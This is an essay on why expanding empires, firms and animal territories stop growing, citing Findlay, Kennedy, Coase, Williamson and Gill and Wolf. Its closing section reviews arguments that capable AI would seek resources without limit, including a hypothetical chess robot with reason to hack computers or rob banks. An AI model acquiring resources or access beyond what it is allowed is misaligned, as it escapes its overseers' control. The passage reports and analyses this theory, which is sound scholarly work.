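So far the conquerors have taken only land and killed or expelled the inhabitants. Most empires kept the inhabitants and made them work, pay taxes or fight. Suppose conquered land adds people in proportion to its area, and the land 60,000 soldiers can hold adds 45,000. The population rises to 135,000, of whom 60,000 are soldiers and 75,000 work.

The best army is now exactly 60,000, the size that was ruinous before. Each extra soldier now brings in about three-eighths of a person as well as land. Total output is 33% higher than the best the conquerors could do alone, but output per head is 11% lower, so whether the original people gain depends on how they share the output with the newcomers.

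Findlay and O'Rourke's *War, Trade and Natural Resources* (2010) uses this extension to explain why Rome grew so much larger than any Greek city. Rome granted citizenship to people it had conquered, while the Greek cities rarely granted it to outsiders. Growth still has an upper limit in this version, because each extra soldier wins less land than the last and so brings in fewer people.

Industry can either lower or raise the limit. Manufacturing needs labour but hardly any land, so it makes each soldier more expensive and each new province less valuable. A state that is short of workers may still want to raid its neighbours for them. Findlay mentions the Burmese kings of the sixteenth to eighteenth centuries, who invaded Thailand mainly to carry off people, especially skilled craftsmen. Factories also make weapons, and an empire with better weapons than its neighbours can hold more land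 with the same army.

### Two empires on one plain

Findlay then replaces the scattered neighbours with a rival empire that chooses its own army. In a simple variant of his model, two peoples of 90,000 each divide a fixed area of land in proportion to the size of their armies, and each produces *Q* = *L*^0.5 × *T*^0.5 as before. If one side has 30,000 soldiers, the other does best with 30,000 too. Each then holds half the land, and neither can gain by changing the size of its army.

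Both would be better off with smaller armies. With 10,000 soldiers each, each side would still hold half the land and produce 15% more. But if one side kept only 10,000, the other would do best with about 21,600, so they would need some way to enforce an agreement to limit their armies.

The frontier can lie closer to one side than the other. Findlay argues that its position depends on the two economies as well as on how well each side fights. His example is China and the nomads again. China had a flourishing industry and could be rich on a compact territory, so it had less reason to fight for more land. The nomads had fewer ways to get rich without fighting, and riding and hunting had already trained them for war.

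### The threshold

The model gives an empire a single limit as long as each additional soldier wins less land than the last. But an army may win almost nothing until it is large enough to defeat whole kingdoms. As it grows toward that size, each additional soldier wins more land than the last, and the empire can then have two stable sizes. The figures below are invented.

| Soldiers | An extra soldier adds | An extra worker adds |
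|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 20,000 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 30,000 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 40,000 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 60,000 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 70,000 | 5.0 | 6.5 |

A people with 10,000 soldiers stays small because another thousand men would produce more as workers than as soldiers. If it reaches 30,000, each further soldier is worth more than a worker, so it has a reason to keep growing until it has 60,000. Assuming straight lines between the rows of the table, it loses 5,000 units of output in growing from 10,000 to 30,000 and gains 15,000 in growing from there to 60,000. If it gives up at 20,000, it has lost 2,500 units with no gain to offset them.

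Findlay thinks an exceptional leader can carry a people across such a threshold. He gives three examples:

- The Arabian tribes stopped feuding after Muhammad united them under Islam, and conquered most of the land from Spain to India.
- Genghis Khan welded the Mongol tribes together and conquered from China to the borders of Poland.
- In the early nineteenth century, Shaka united the Zulus in southern Africa through new ways of fighting and terror against rival chiefs.

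The Mongols fit the model best. Genghis Khan, born around 1162, did not rule all the tribes until 1206. Findlay and O'Rourke quote the historian Michal Biran's remark that uniting the eastern steppe took him longer than conquering half the world. The political scientist Rein Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, puts the Mongol state at 4 million km² in 1206 and 24 million in 1309.

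The Arab conquests took longer than the single generation Findlay gives them. By Taagepera's figures, the Caliphate covered 6.7 million km² in 661, 29 years after Muhammad's death, and didn't reach its peak of 11.1 million km² until around 720.

The model explains these empires' growth better than their collapse. It implies that the larger size, once reached, should be as stable as the smaller one, yet Findlay observes that all three conquests were hard to sustain. To explain this, he turns to Ibn Khaldun, a fourteenth-century Arab historian, who thought that a conquering group loses its solidarity after a time. That explanation is plausible but is not part of the model. The examples are also all successes. Other leaders may have tried to unite their neighbours and failed, so the famous cases cannot show how often attempts to cross the threshold succeed.

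### Gilpin's account and imperial overstretch

Political scientists had reached a similar conclusion without algebra. In the chapter *Growth and Expansion* of *War and Change in World Politics*, Robert Gilpin (1981) assumed that a state will try to expand until the marginal cost of further expansion equals or exceeds the marginal benefit. He counted gains in political influence and control over the world economy as expansion, as well as gains in land.

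Gilpin thought that expansion at first helps a state expand further, because a more powerful state controls more resources, which make it more powerful still, and it benefits from economies of scale. If this continued, one state would eventually rule everyone. He argued that none has done so because opposing forces make each further gain take more resources and bring less benefit.

A state that stops where Gilpin says it should will find that its last province barely pays for itself, but its earlier conquests can still bring in a large surplus. An unprofitable frontier therefore does not mean that the whole empire is a burden. Gilpin's rule is very hard to test, because unless somebody can measure the costs and benefits separately, any place where a state stops can count as the place where costs equaled benefits.

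The historian Paul Kennedy made the term "imperial overstretch" famous in his 1987 book *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*. In their model, Findlay and O'Rourke represent overstretch as a ruler keeping an army larger than the optimal size for the sake of glory. Findlay's example is the Habsburgs, who spent the riches of their overseas possessions trying to hold Flanders.

The earlier example shows how quickly this becomes expensive. Suppose soldiers earn as much as workers, and workers earn what one more worker would add to output. Workers' wages then take half of output, whatever the size of the army. With 30,000 soldiers, the army's pay takes another 25%. With 45,000, it takes the entire other half, although output has fallen by only 4%. An overgrown army can therefore leave the government with no money for anything else long before it makes the country much poorer.

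Kennedy defined overstretch more broadly, in a 1990 exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books, as a gap between a power's resources and its obligations. He distinguished a "German" variant, in which a state overreaches militarily, from a "British" one, in which its economy falls behind. In the British variant, a state can become overstretched without taking any new territory. If its economy grows by 2% a year and its rivals' by 4%, then after 35 years its output will have doubled, but it will have halved relative to theirs.

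#### The forecast for the United States

Kennedy argued that the United States still had the same military obligations as a quarter of a century earlier, when its share of the world economy was much larger. At the time it spent more than 6% of its national product on defence, while Japan spent barely more than 1%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Officials Upset by Book Saying U.S. Is Courting Decline*. Kennedy wrote cautiously that the country "runs the risk of what might roughly be termed 'imperial overstretch'".

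The political scientist Joseph Nye replied that the American share of world product had held steady at about 23% for a decade and a half. He thought the United States could afford both reform at home and leadership abroad but lacked the will. When Nye and Kennedy argued about this earlier, in 1989, Kennedy described the American decline as relative to 1945 and added that the Soviet Union was in a much worse state. They agreed that further decline was not inevitable.

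The main criticism came after the Soviet Union collapsed and the American economy recovered. Nau (2001), in *Why ‘The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers’ was wrong*, pointed out that the United States grew an average of 4.3% a year from 1983 to 1989, while spending heavily on defence, and 3.6% a year from 1992 to 1999. The government was running large surpluses by the end of the century. Japan, which Kennedy had expected to rise, had gone into a long slump. Russia kept declining after it gave up its empire, so the cost of holding the empire could not have been its only problem.

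Nau thought the forecast failed because Kennedy treated economic growth as something that happens to countries. The forecast left out domestic reform, which can restore a state's resources without the state retreating from its obligations. This is a fair criticism of the theory, and the forecast was clearly wrong about the 1990s.

Nau's own expectations did not hold up much better. He thought China might just as easily fall further behind as catch up. Looking back on the debate in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers redux*, Kennedy (2023) wrote that China's economy might already be larger than America's. He admitted that his book might have been badly timed if it had come out in 1991.

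The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in 1988 that people who forecast American decline, as Kennedy did, help to prevent it (Phenomenal World, 2026). If he was right, the danger may have been real even though the United States recovered in the 1990s.

Even a correct forecast would have been about relative decline. A state can lose first place in the world economy without losing any territory.

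### Two weeks from the capital

Distant provinces are harder to control, partly because orders and reports take longer to travel. In *Quantitative Dynamics of Human Empires*, Marchetti and Ausubel studied twenty empires and concluded that each could grow only until its edge was about fourteen days' travel from the capital by the fastest means available. At that distance, a ruler in the capital could send an order to the furthest province and have an answer in about four weeks.

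Some of their cases fit well. Inca relay runners covered 250 km a day and could carry a message from Cuzco to the furthest part of the empire in fourteen days. Persian couriers needed about fifteen days to reach the remotest areas. The Roman, Seljuk, Ottoman and Mogul empires all levelled off at around 4 million km², which Marchetti and Ausubel attribute to their similar transport speeds.

Other cases fit badly. The Caliphate grew to more than twice the size of the Roman empire and the Mongol empire to about six times, though neither had transport faster than a horse. Spain and Britain ruled places that were months away by ship. Marchetti and Ausubel's explanation is that such empires appointed viceroys to govern on the spot. They call this a weak and dangerous solution, but both empires lasted for centuries.

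It is also unclear how much territory the rule allows. Persian couriers could cover the 1,600 miles between Sardis and Susa in a week, or about 370 km a day. In fourteen days they could travel about 5,150 km, and a circle with that radius has an area of 83 million km², while the Persian empire reached 5.5 million. Couriers could keep up this speed only where there were roads and relay stations, which the empire built to hold land it had conquered. Travel time therefore limits an empire's size but also partly depends on it.

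Marchetti and Ausubel also found that each empire's growth followed an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then levelling off. But they fitted the curves after they knew how large each empire had become, and the growth of many things that reach a maximum roughly follows such a curve. They explain the fourteen days by a supposed instinct, which they trace to women's fertility, to renew submission to a chief every lunar month. They offer no direct evidence for this instinct, and the delay in getting an answer is enough to explain why distance makes governing harder.

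Findlay and O'Rourke borrow the historian Owen Lattimore's distinction between military range, within which an army can strike effectively, and administrative range, within which a state can rule directly. Where military range is longer, the ruler can leave the land in between to vassals, who pay tribute because they know the army can reach them. This lets an empire grow past the point where direct rule costs more than it brings in, although vassals are also best placed to break away.

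### Gains that pay for further gains

In cumulative expansion, each gain makes the next one easier. Whether this happens depends largely on how many soldiers a new province supplies and how many it ties down. A province of 100,000 people may tie down 2,000 soldiers, or 20 per thousand inhabitants, and supply none if its people resist as strongly as the insurgents in Malaya did. If they accept their new rulers as the Germans did after 1945, it may tie down only 220. If it also supplies 3,000 recruits, the conqueror has 2,780 more soldiers for the next war.

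#### Rome

Rome is the best-documented ancient case. In 338 BC it had about 350,000 free inhabitants and 5,500 km² of land, according to estimates that Findlay and O'Rourke cite. By 264 BC it had about 900,000 and more than 26,000 km². By about 130 BC it controlled the whole Mediterranean basin.

Rome gave full or partial citizenship to many of the neighbours it defeated and made others allies, who had to send troops. Each victory therefore gave it more men for the next campaign. Its politics also encouraged war, because the two consuls who led the state served for a single year and had little time to win a triumph. Successful wars brought plunder to the rich and land to the smallholders who filled the legions.

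The way Rome stationed its army shows how well it had absorbed its older conquests. Under the emperors it had about 400,000 soldiers for some 60 million people, or between six and seven per thousand. In AD 200 Rome kept ten legions along the Danube and only one in Italy, where it had once had to fight for every region. Self-governing cities and local elites ran most of the provinces, so the emperors needed few officials.

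This growth eventually stopped. Augustus, the first emperor, cut the army from sixty legions to about thirty after the civil wars. In AD 9 German tribes destroyed three legions in the Teutoburg forest, and he gave up trying to expand beyond the Rhine and the Danube. Later emperors added a few provinces, including Dacia, north of the Danube, where captured treasure more than paid for five years of war. But the empire never again grew as fast as it had under the Republic, and in the third century it still held most of what Augustus had left it.

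Rome's conquests destroyed the Republic, though Rome kept its empire. Rich men bought up land and worked it with slaves, which ruined many of the small farmers who had served in the legions. Long campaigns made soldiers loyal to their generals, and the generals fought each other until one of them ruled alone.

#### Qin

The state of Qin grew in a similar way in ancient China. From the fourth century BC its government registered households, taxed them directly and conscripted their men, and it applied the same system to land it conquered. In 316 BC it took Sichuan, whose grain later helped feed its armies. Taagepera adds that Qin used light cavalry, an innovation from the Middle East, against its rivals.

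The Qin dynasty fell in 206 BC, only fifteen years after unifying China. Its government was overextended, but the state it had created was not too large to last. After a few years of civil war, the Han dynasty reunited most of the same territory and ruled it for about four centuries.

A growing state may not have to fight for every gain. *Annexation or Conquest?*, a paper on the economics of empire building, distinguishes attempted conquest from annexation, which can be voluntary or the result of a threat. The larger an army becomes, the more likely a weak neighbour is to give in without a battle. Each conquest can then make the next one easier, even if the conquered province sends no recruits.

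#### Does it pay to conquer an industrial country?

Rome and Qin mainly conquered farmers, but Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, concluded that a ruthless invader can also profit from an industrial society by repressing opposition and forcing people to collaborate. He studied the German occupations of the two world wars, the Allied occupation of the Ruhr between them, the Japanese empire, and Soviet economic relations with Eastern Europe. His conclusion contradicts the common argument that modern economies are different because nobody can force engineers and managers to work well.

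In *Vassals can be good for you*, a review of the book, Danchev was unconvinced and asked whether conquest was paying in Bosnia, Chechnya, Gaza or Sumatra. Most of these places were poor or at war, so they are a weak test of a claim about rich industrial societies.

A better objection is that Liberman's question is narrower than whether expansion benefits the conqueror overall. A province can be profitable even if conquering it brings a stronger enemy into the war. Germany extracted a great deal from occupied Europe in the Second World War and still lost all of it to a coalition with far greater resources. Liberman's evidence does undermine the idea that modern conquests always drain the conqueror. If conquests can add to its strength, an industrial empire may also be able to use each one to help make the next, unless other states stop it.

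### How long large states last

Taagepera measured the area of large states over five thousand years, mostly from historical atlases. He defined rise time as the time a state takes to grow from 20% to 80% of its stable maximum area. He defined duration as the time it spends above half of that maximum, so a state can lose almost half its land and still count as lasting.

The median duration of 78 large states that had run their full course was 130 years, and it did not change over the five millennia. Only sixteen lasted 300 years or more. States that rose faster also tended to contract sooner. His average trend, with duration *D* and rise time *R* in years, is:

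*D* = 25 × √*R*

By the formula, a state that takes 25 years to rise would last 125 years, and one that takes 100 would last 250. Taagepera calls the correlation weak, and some empires fit it poorly. Going by his area figures, the Mongol empire took about 40 years to rise and lasted roughly 85, when the formula gives 158. The Ottoman empire took about 80 years to rise and lasted 390, when the formula gives about 220. The correlation does not show that rapid growth causes collapse, because an empire that one exceptional leader puts together may grow quickly and then break up when his heirs quarrel.

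#### Does expansion always reverse?

The figure of 130 years seems to support the claim that it does, but Taagepera could measure a full duration only for states that had already contracted, so his sample of 78 cannot show how many large states contract. Six of the fifteen largest states in history still existed when he wrote: Russia, Canada, China, the United States, Brazil and Australia.

The United States is the clearest case of growth that stopped without reversing. By Taagepera's figures, it grew from 2.3 million km² in 1790 to 9.4 million in 1867, when it bought Alaska. It later added the Philippines and a few other islands, gave the Philippines independence in 1946, and was back at 9.4 million. It may still contract one day, but a claim that every state will eventually shrink can't be disproved unless it sets a time limit. Waltz's claim that balance always returns has the same weakness.

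Some empires shrank because of expansion itself, as Napoleon's did after he invaded Russia. Others shrank because their neighbours learned to fight better, their rivals' economies grew faster, or the ruling family quarrelled. Any of these can happen without the empire overexpanding, and in Findlay's model an empire that stops at the right size is still exposed to all of them.

#### Fewer and larger states

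While individual empires came and went, large states as a group took over most of the world. Taagepera measured this with an "effective number" of states, which gives large ones more weight. If *s* is each state's share of the world's land, then:

effective number = 1/Σ*s*²

The effective number is 2 when two states each hold half the land, and 3 when four states hold 45%, 29%, 21% and 5% of it. Taagepera estimates that it fell from about a million before 3000 BC to 24 in 1995. The early figure is extremely rough, but the fall was enormous on any estimate.

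It was not steady. The number reached a low of 9 in 1925, when the British empire was at its largest, and rose to 24 as the European empires and then the Soviet Union broke up. The pieces of an empire can be very large themselves. Canada and Australia, both once part of the British empire, are each bigger than the Roman empire was.

Part of the fall also came from states claiming land where hardly anyone lived, such as northern Siberia and the Australian desert. When Taagepera counts people instead of land, the effective number is about 5 around AD 100, about 5 again after 1800, and 15 in 1995. By that measure there has been no lasting increase in concentration for nearly two thousand years.

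Taagepera's trend lines meet at a single world state around the year 4000, but he warns against treating this as a prediction. In 1967 the anthropologist Raoul Naroll, who had studied the great past empires, projected an even chance of a world state by about 2200. He assumed there would always be at least one state as large as the Soviet Union, and saw no reason to expect the Soviet Union to break up.

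## Limits to growth in firms and animal territories

Firms and territorial birds have rivals, but they don't normally face an army waiting to drive them back. They still stop expanding, usually because running a larger organisation or guarding a larger area uses more resources than the extra size brings in.

### Why one firm does not do everything

The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) that firms exist because using a market has costs. In principle, workers could sell every task on a market, but buyers would have to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. An employer replaces many of these contracts with a single one, in which a worker agrees to follow instructions within certain limits.

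Coase then gave three reasons why one huge firm does not produce everything. The cost of organising each additional transaction may rise as the firm grows. The person in charge may make more mistakes about where to use people and materials. A large firm may also have to pay more for some of what it needs, for example if able managers would rather run their own small businesses.

A firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as buying the same thing on the open market or from another firm. Coase expected costs inside the firm to be higher when its activities are far apart or very different from each other, and when prices are likely to change.

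Suppose that each purchase on the market costs 50 in searching and bargaining, and that organising the *n*th transaction inside the firm costs 20 + 0.1*n*. The two costs are equal at 300 transactions, where the firm has saved 4,500 compared with buying everything. If it grows to 400, its total saving falls to 4,000, and at 600 it is no better off than a firm that buys everything. A firm that grows too large therefore loses money gradually, and it can correct the mistake by closing departments and buying from outside again.

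### Control loss

In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), the economist Oliver Williamson modelled why large organisations become harder to run. One manager can direct only a few people, so a larger firm needs more layers of managers. At each layer, some of the leader's intent is lost as people misunderstand orders or pass on incomplete reports. Williamson called this control loss. It compounds because each layer works from what the layer above passed on.

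In a simplified version, each manager directs five people, 90% of the intended work survives each layer, and a worker costs 0.6 of what he would produce if nothing were lost. Ignoring managers' pay, a firm with *n* layers has 5^*n* workers and earns:

surplus = 5^*n* × (0.9^*n* − 0.6)

| Layers | Workers | Intended work that survives | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 81% | 5 |
| 3 | 125 | 73% | 16 |
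| 4 | 625 | 66% | 35 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 59% | −30 |

The best firm has four layers. A fifth would multiply output by 4.5 but wages by five, and the firm would start to lose money. The surplus per worker falls well before that, from 0.21 with two layers to 0.06 with four, so a shrinking profit margin does not show that a firm is too large.

The best size for a firm depends heavily on managers' pay. A firm with three layers has 31 managers, including its head. If managers cost as much as workers, the three-layer firm loses about 2.5, and the best firm has only two layers and 25 workers.

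The model assumes that control loss is unavoidable, but whether it is depends on how supervision works. Calvo and a co-author showed that control loss can limit a firm's size if employees know when someone is checking their work. If employees cannot tell, the number of layers does not limit the firm's size, presumably because they have to work properly all the time.

van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, reached a much gloomier conclusion. They let the quality of communication in Williamson's model change over time and simulated the results. They argue that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable and cannot recover, even if nothing around it changes. This would be a reversal rather than a stop. But they call it a conjecture, and a simulation can show only that it is plausible. Like Waltz's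 claim about hegemony, it also sets no time limit.

### How information technology moves the limit

Coase thought the telephone and the telegraph would tend to make firms larger, because they made it cheaper to manage people at a distance. In a footnote he added that most inventions also make markets cheaper to use. If the telephone reduced the cost of using markets more than the cost of managing, firms would shrink.

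In the earlier example, a computer network could make the firm's best size smaller or larger. If the network cuts the cost of a market purchase from 50 to 30, and the cost of organising the *n*th transaction inside the firm from 20 + 0.1*n* to 10 + 0.1*n*, the best size falls from 300 transactions to 200. If it instead leaves the market cost at 50 and halves the rate at which inside costs rise, the best size doubles from 300 to 600.

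In the control-loss example, a small improvement can greatly increase the best size for a firm. If 95% of the intended work survives each layer instead of 90%, the best firm has nine layers and almost two million workers instead of four layers and 625 workers. If technology lets each manager direct ten people instead of five, the best firm still has four layers but 10,000 workers. Any limit of this kind is very hard to predict because nobody can measure the loss at each layer precisely enough to tell these cases apart. Even a firm that could profitably employ two million people has no reason to do so if it can buy the same work for less on the market.

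### What happens when large firms buy others

Buying another company is a quick way to grow, and the buyer's share price gives a rough measure of whether investors think the purchase is a mistake. Moeller, Schlingemann and Stulz (2003), in *Wealth Destruction on a Massive Scale?*, studied 4,136 acquisitions by listed American firms from 1998 to 2001. Over the three days around the announcements, changes in the buyers' market value cost their shareholders a total of $240 billion, or 12 cents for every dollar spent on acquisitions.

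A few very large losses account for this total. In 87 of the deals, the buyer lost more than $1 billion, and together these buyers lost $397 billion. The buyers in all the other deals gained a combined $157 billion. The 87 deals were only 2% of the acquisitions but 43% of the money spent. When the target was a listed company, Moeller and colleagues could add the results for buyer and seller together, and the combined value fell by $134 billion, so the buyers' losses did not simply go to the sellers.

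Many of the firms that made the worst deals had a good record. On average, investors had welcomed their earlier acquisitions, and the market valued the firms very highly. Moeller and colleagues suggest that these high valuations let managers keep buying after they had run out of good opportunities. The Soviet command made a similar mistake in early 1943, when it enlarged its plans after each success.

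These losses probably overstate the harm that the acquisitions themselves did. In the 87 deals, the buyer's value fell by an average of $2.31 for every dollar it spent. Even a worthless purchase would have lost the buyer only $1 for every dollar spent, so investors must also have lowered their opinion of the buyer's existing business.

The same three economists also examined 12,023 acquisitions over about twenty years and found that large buyers did worse than small ones. NBER's *Big Firms Lose Value in Acquisitions* (2003), which summarises the study, reports that large firms lost $226 billion, while firms no bigger than the smallest quarter of companies on the New York Stock Exchange gained $8 billion. But about 95% of the losses came after 1993, so the result reflects one stock-market boom as well as the size of the buyers.

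Three days may also be too short to judge a merger. *Winning by Losing* (Malmendier, Moretti and Peters, 2018) examines close contests between firms bidding for the same company. Winners and losers had earned almost the same returns for the three years beforehand, so the losers are a good guide to how the winners would have done without the merger. Over the next three years, the losers' shares did 24% better than the winners'. This is stronger evidence that the mergers themselves hurt the buyers than the announcement figures are, although contested takeovers may be unusually expensive.

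Later buyers seem to have done better. *Value creation from M&As* (Alexandridis, Antypas and Travlos, 2017) reports that after 2009, buyers gained an average of $62 million around the announcement of deals worth at least $500 million. That was $325 million better than in 1990–2009. *Bidder-Specific Synergies and the Evolution of Acquirer Returns* (Dessaint, Eckbo and Golubov, 2025) finds that buyers' average returns have hardly changed over four decades. The two results are compatible because a few giant deals can dominate an average in dollars while barely affecting an average of percentage returns. Large acquisitions can go badly wrong, but there is no fixed size beyond which a firm always loses by buying another.

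### Firms that keep growing

Canback points out in *Limits of Firm Size* that if size had no disadvantages, industries would become more and more concentrated until one firm was left. That has not happened, but some firms have kept growing at sizes that would once have seemed impossible to manage. Amazon reported sales of about $107 billion and some 230,000 employees for 2015, and about $638 billion and more than 1.5 million employees for 2024.

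Walmart looks more like a firm that has stopped growing. It has employed between two and two and a half million people for well over a decade. Both companies are unusually successful, so they are weak evidence of what usually happens to large firms, but they do rule out a universal limit of a few thousand or even a million employees. A firm can also avoid some control loss by running its divisions almost as separate businesses, so that fewer decisions have to pass through every layer.

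### Territories worth defending

An animal that defends a territory spends time and energy and risks injury. In *The Evolution of Diversity in Avian Territorial Systems* (1964), the biologist Jerram Brown argued that natural selection favours defending a territory only when the benefits outweigh this effort and risk, a condition he called economic defendability. A bird that defends a territory for its food benefits only while the food it secures is worth more to it than the effort and risk of keeping intruders out.

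Brandt's cormorants, for example, nest on cliffs and islands along the Pacific coast and feed at sea. They cannot defend the sea, so each pair guards only its nest and a few feet of ground. Male sage grouse could defend food for their young but do not, because there is enough for all. Instead, they fight over small display grounds, where the dominant males get most of the matings.

Brown's balance includes mates, nesting places and safety from predators as well as food. Breeding male calliope hummingbirds, for example, defend territories even when they could feed faster elsewhere. Someone who counted only nectar would wrongly conclude that these males were defending more territory than was worthwhile.

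### Sunbirds in Kenya

The ecologists Frank Gill and Larry Wolf measured this balance for golden-winged sunbirds, which feed on nectar near Lake Naivasha in Kenya. In *Revisiting Gill and Wolf 1975*, Gill told Sridhar (2020) that they had set out to measure costs and benefits in animal behaviour generally and that Brown's papers were "seminal".

College of the Holy Cross' *Modeling Resource Competition* works through a 1975 calculation of a sunbird's energy use. The bird needs about 13 kilocalories a day. It uses 0.4 an hour while sitting, about 1 while foraging and 3 while chasing intruders. If each flower holds an average of *V* microlitres of nectar, the bird has to forage for 7.74/*V* hours a day. Defending flowers leaves more nectar in each one, so the bird can spend less time foraging and more time sitting.

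Each hour of sitting instead of foraging saves 0.6 kilocalories, and each hour of chasing instead of sitting costs 2.6. If undefended flowers hold *u* microlitres and defended ones hold *d*, the bird breaks even when:

minutes of defence per day = 107 × (1/*u* − 1/*d*)

| Undefended nectar | Defended nectar | Foraging time saved | Most defence worth doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 µl | 2 µl | 3.9 hours | 54 minutes |
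| 2 µl | 3 µl | 1.3 hours | 18 minutes |
| 4 µl | 6 µl | 0.6 hours | 9 minutes |

Gill and Wolf found that territorial birds spent about 17 minutes a day on defence. This much defence would only just be worthwhile if it raised the nectar from 2 to 3 microlitres, and would not be worthwhile if it raised it from 4 to 6, because a bird with plenty of nectar already feeds quickly and gains little by chasing others away.

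The match between 17 and 18 minutes is less impressive than it looks, because Gill and Wolf estimated their birds' energy use from studies of other birds rather than measuring it. The 18 minutes also depends on how much defence increases the nectar. If defence raised nectar from 2 to 4 microlitres, up to 27 minutes of defence would be worthwhile.

Gill and Wolf's later paper, *Nectar Loss by Golden-Winged Sunbirds to Competitors* (1979), measured how much nectar the birds lost to rivals. Observers marked flower heads and recorded every visitor during four-hour morning sessions. Males with territories lost about 8% of their potential nectar to other birds, and males without them lost at least 36%. To make up for these losses, territorial males had to forage 17% longer and the others 72% longer. Most of the territorial data came from the dry year of 1973 and most of the non-territorial data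 from the wetter year of 1975, so defence may not explain the whole difference.

In 1975 most birds did not defend flowers, and undefended flowers gave males about 2.7 microlitres of nectar per visit. Under Gill and Wolf's model, a territory would have been worth defending only if it gave at least 4.0 microlitres, assuming the bird spent 2% of its day on defence. Without any rivals, the flowers would have given about 4.4 microlitres, and a territorial bird that still lost 8% of that would have got almost exactly 4.0. The birds' behaviour fits the model, but the estimated yield was too close to the threshold for this to be a decisive test.

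Animals also adjust how much ground they defend. When researchers covered half the flowers in a hummingbird's territory, the bird enlarged it, according to Stanford University's *Optimally Foraging Hummers*. Eberhard and Ewald (1994) report that the territories of two reef fish species shrank when researchers added competitors but did not change when the food supply did. The best territory size therefore depends on both the number of intruders and the food supply, and the relative importance of each differs between species.

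### What turns a stop into a reversal

Coase's firm, Williamson's hierarchy and Findlay's empire each have a best size, and growing a little past it reduces the gain without eliminating it. A sunbird that overexpands can correct the mistake almost immediately. Gill and Wolf recorded the lowest nectar yields, below 2 microlitres per flower, just before birds abandoned their territories. A sunbird's energy reserves are so small that it cannot use more energy than it takes in for more than a few days.

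A firm can borrow to run at a loss for years, which lets it grow further past its best size, but it still owes the money when it shrinks again. The firm with 625 workers, for example, earns 35 a year. If it borrows to expand to 3,125 workers, it starts losing 30 a year. If it then returns to its old size, it earns 35 again before interest, but interest of 50 a year on the loan would leave it losing 15 a year.

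Some evidence from real mergers suggests that debt is dangerous. An earlier version of *Winning by Losing* (Malmendier, Moretti and Peters, 2012) found especially poor results when the buyer paid in cash, and buyers' debt rose after these mergers. The comparison does not prove that the debt caused the poor results, and a buyer whose shares do badly may still be larger than before.

Commitments that a firm cannot get out of have a similar effect even without debt. If the same firm has given its 2,500 new workers three-year contracts, it loses 90 before it can shrink, which is more than it used to earn in surplus over two and a half years. An invading army has this problem in an extreme form, because it cannot dismiss the troops guarding its road without losing its supplies.

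Rivals can force a firm to shrink even if it never overexpanded. If a competitor cuts prices by 10%, the firm with 625 workers goes from earning 35 a year to losing about 6. With 125 workers it would still earn 7, so it would have to shed four-fifths of its workforce to make a profit.

A rival must also be able to exploit the weakness. In *Residency in white-eared hummingbirds (Hylocharis leucotis) and its effect in territorial contest*, no resident lost its feeding territory during the study, although larger hummingbirds were harder to drive away. These intruders made the territory less valuable by taking some of the nectar.

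## Whether an AI's acquisition of resources would limit itself

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a capable AI would try to acquire resources almost regardless of its purpose. If they are right, it matters whether anything would limit that acquisition, and whether the limit would slow it, stop it or reverse it.

### Three claims about resources

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and lessons, so the robot has a reason to acquire both. Its goal includes no rule against breaking into computers or robbing banks. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) lists space, time, free energy and matter as resources that help with almost every goal, and calls the tendency to seek them a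 drive. *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) defines a drive as a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it.

Bostrom called the general idea instrumental convergence. Some means, such as resources, make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a very wide range of goals and situations. He inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue these means.

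Hardly anyone disputes that resources are useful, but it doesn't follow that an agent will seek them, or that it will go on seeking them however many it has. A province can be useful and still tie down more troops than it supplies, so an agent has a reason to seek something only if it would gain more than it would use up in getting and keeping it. The agent would seek resources without limit only if it found this to be true of every additional unit.

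Omohundro's own theory includes a rule that could make an AI stop acquiring resources. Under his "resource balance principle", a rational system divides its resources so that an extra unit adds the same expected value wherever it goes. If the robot could win three more games by spending another hour of computing on chess, but only two by spending it on getting more computers, it should play chess. Findlay's empire chooses between soldiers and workers in the same way. But Omohundro also points out that an agent that gets resources early can use them for longer and keep others from taking them, so even an agent that will later stop has a reason to expand quickly at first.

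Bostrom thought advanced technology would make resources so easy to get that even a tiny benefit would justify acquiring more. In his example, an AI wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep gathering resources to check and recheck the count, provided this had no relevant drawback and it had nothing better to do. So even a very modest goal can lead to unlimited acquisition if getting more resources takes almost no effort. Bostrom accepted that an agent without such technology, or one competing with equals, might not find further expansion worthwhile.

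### Regions and "cheap lunches"

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the argument into a mathematical model. They divide the universe into regions. At each step the agent distributes its resources among them and chooses an action in each, and the resources it has put into a region determine what it can do there. An action can use up resources, produce new ones or change the state of the region. At the end, the agent values the final state *s* of each of the *n* regions and adds up the values:

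*U* = *U*₁(*s*₁) + *U*₂(*s*₂) + … + *U*ₙ(*s*ₙ)

The agent chooses the plan with the highest total value. If a region has the same value whatever state it is in, it is useful to the agent only as a source of supplies.

The assumption about resource use is in the paper's definition of a "cheap lunch", a plan for one region that may need resources to carry out but causes no permanent loss of them, and that produces something new. The paper's example is solar panels, which take energy to build and later generate enough to replace it.

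They then prove three theorems. If an agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there is compatible with one of the agent's best plans, at least one best plan takes resources from the region. If those resources also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without any extra resources, every best plan takes them. An agent that cares about the region will also take them if it gains more elsewhere than it could lose from any change to the region.

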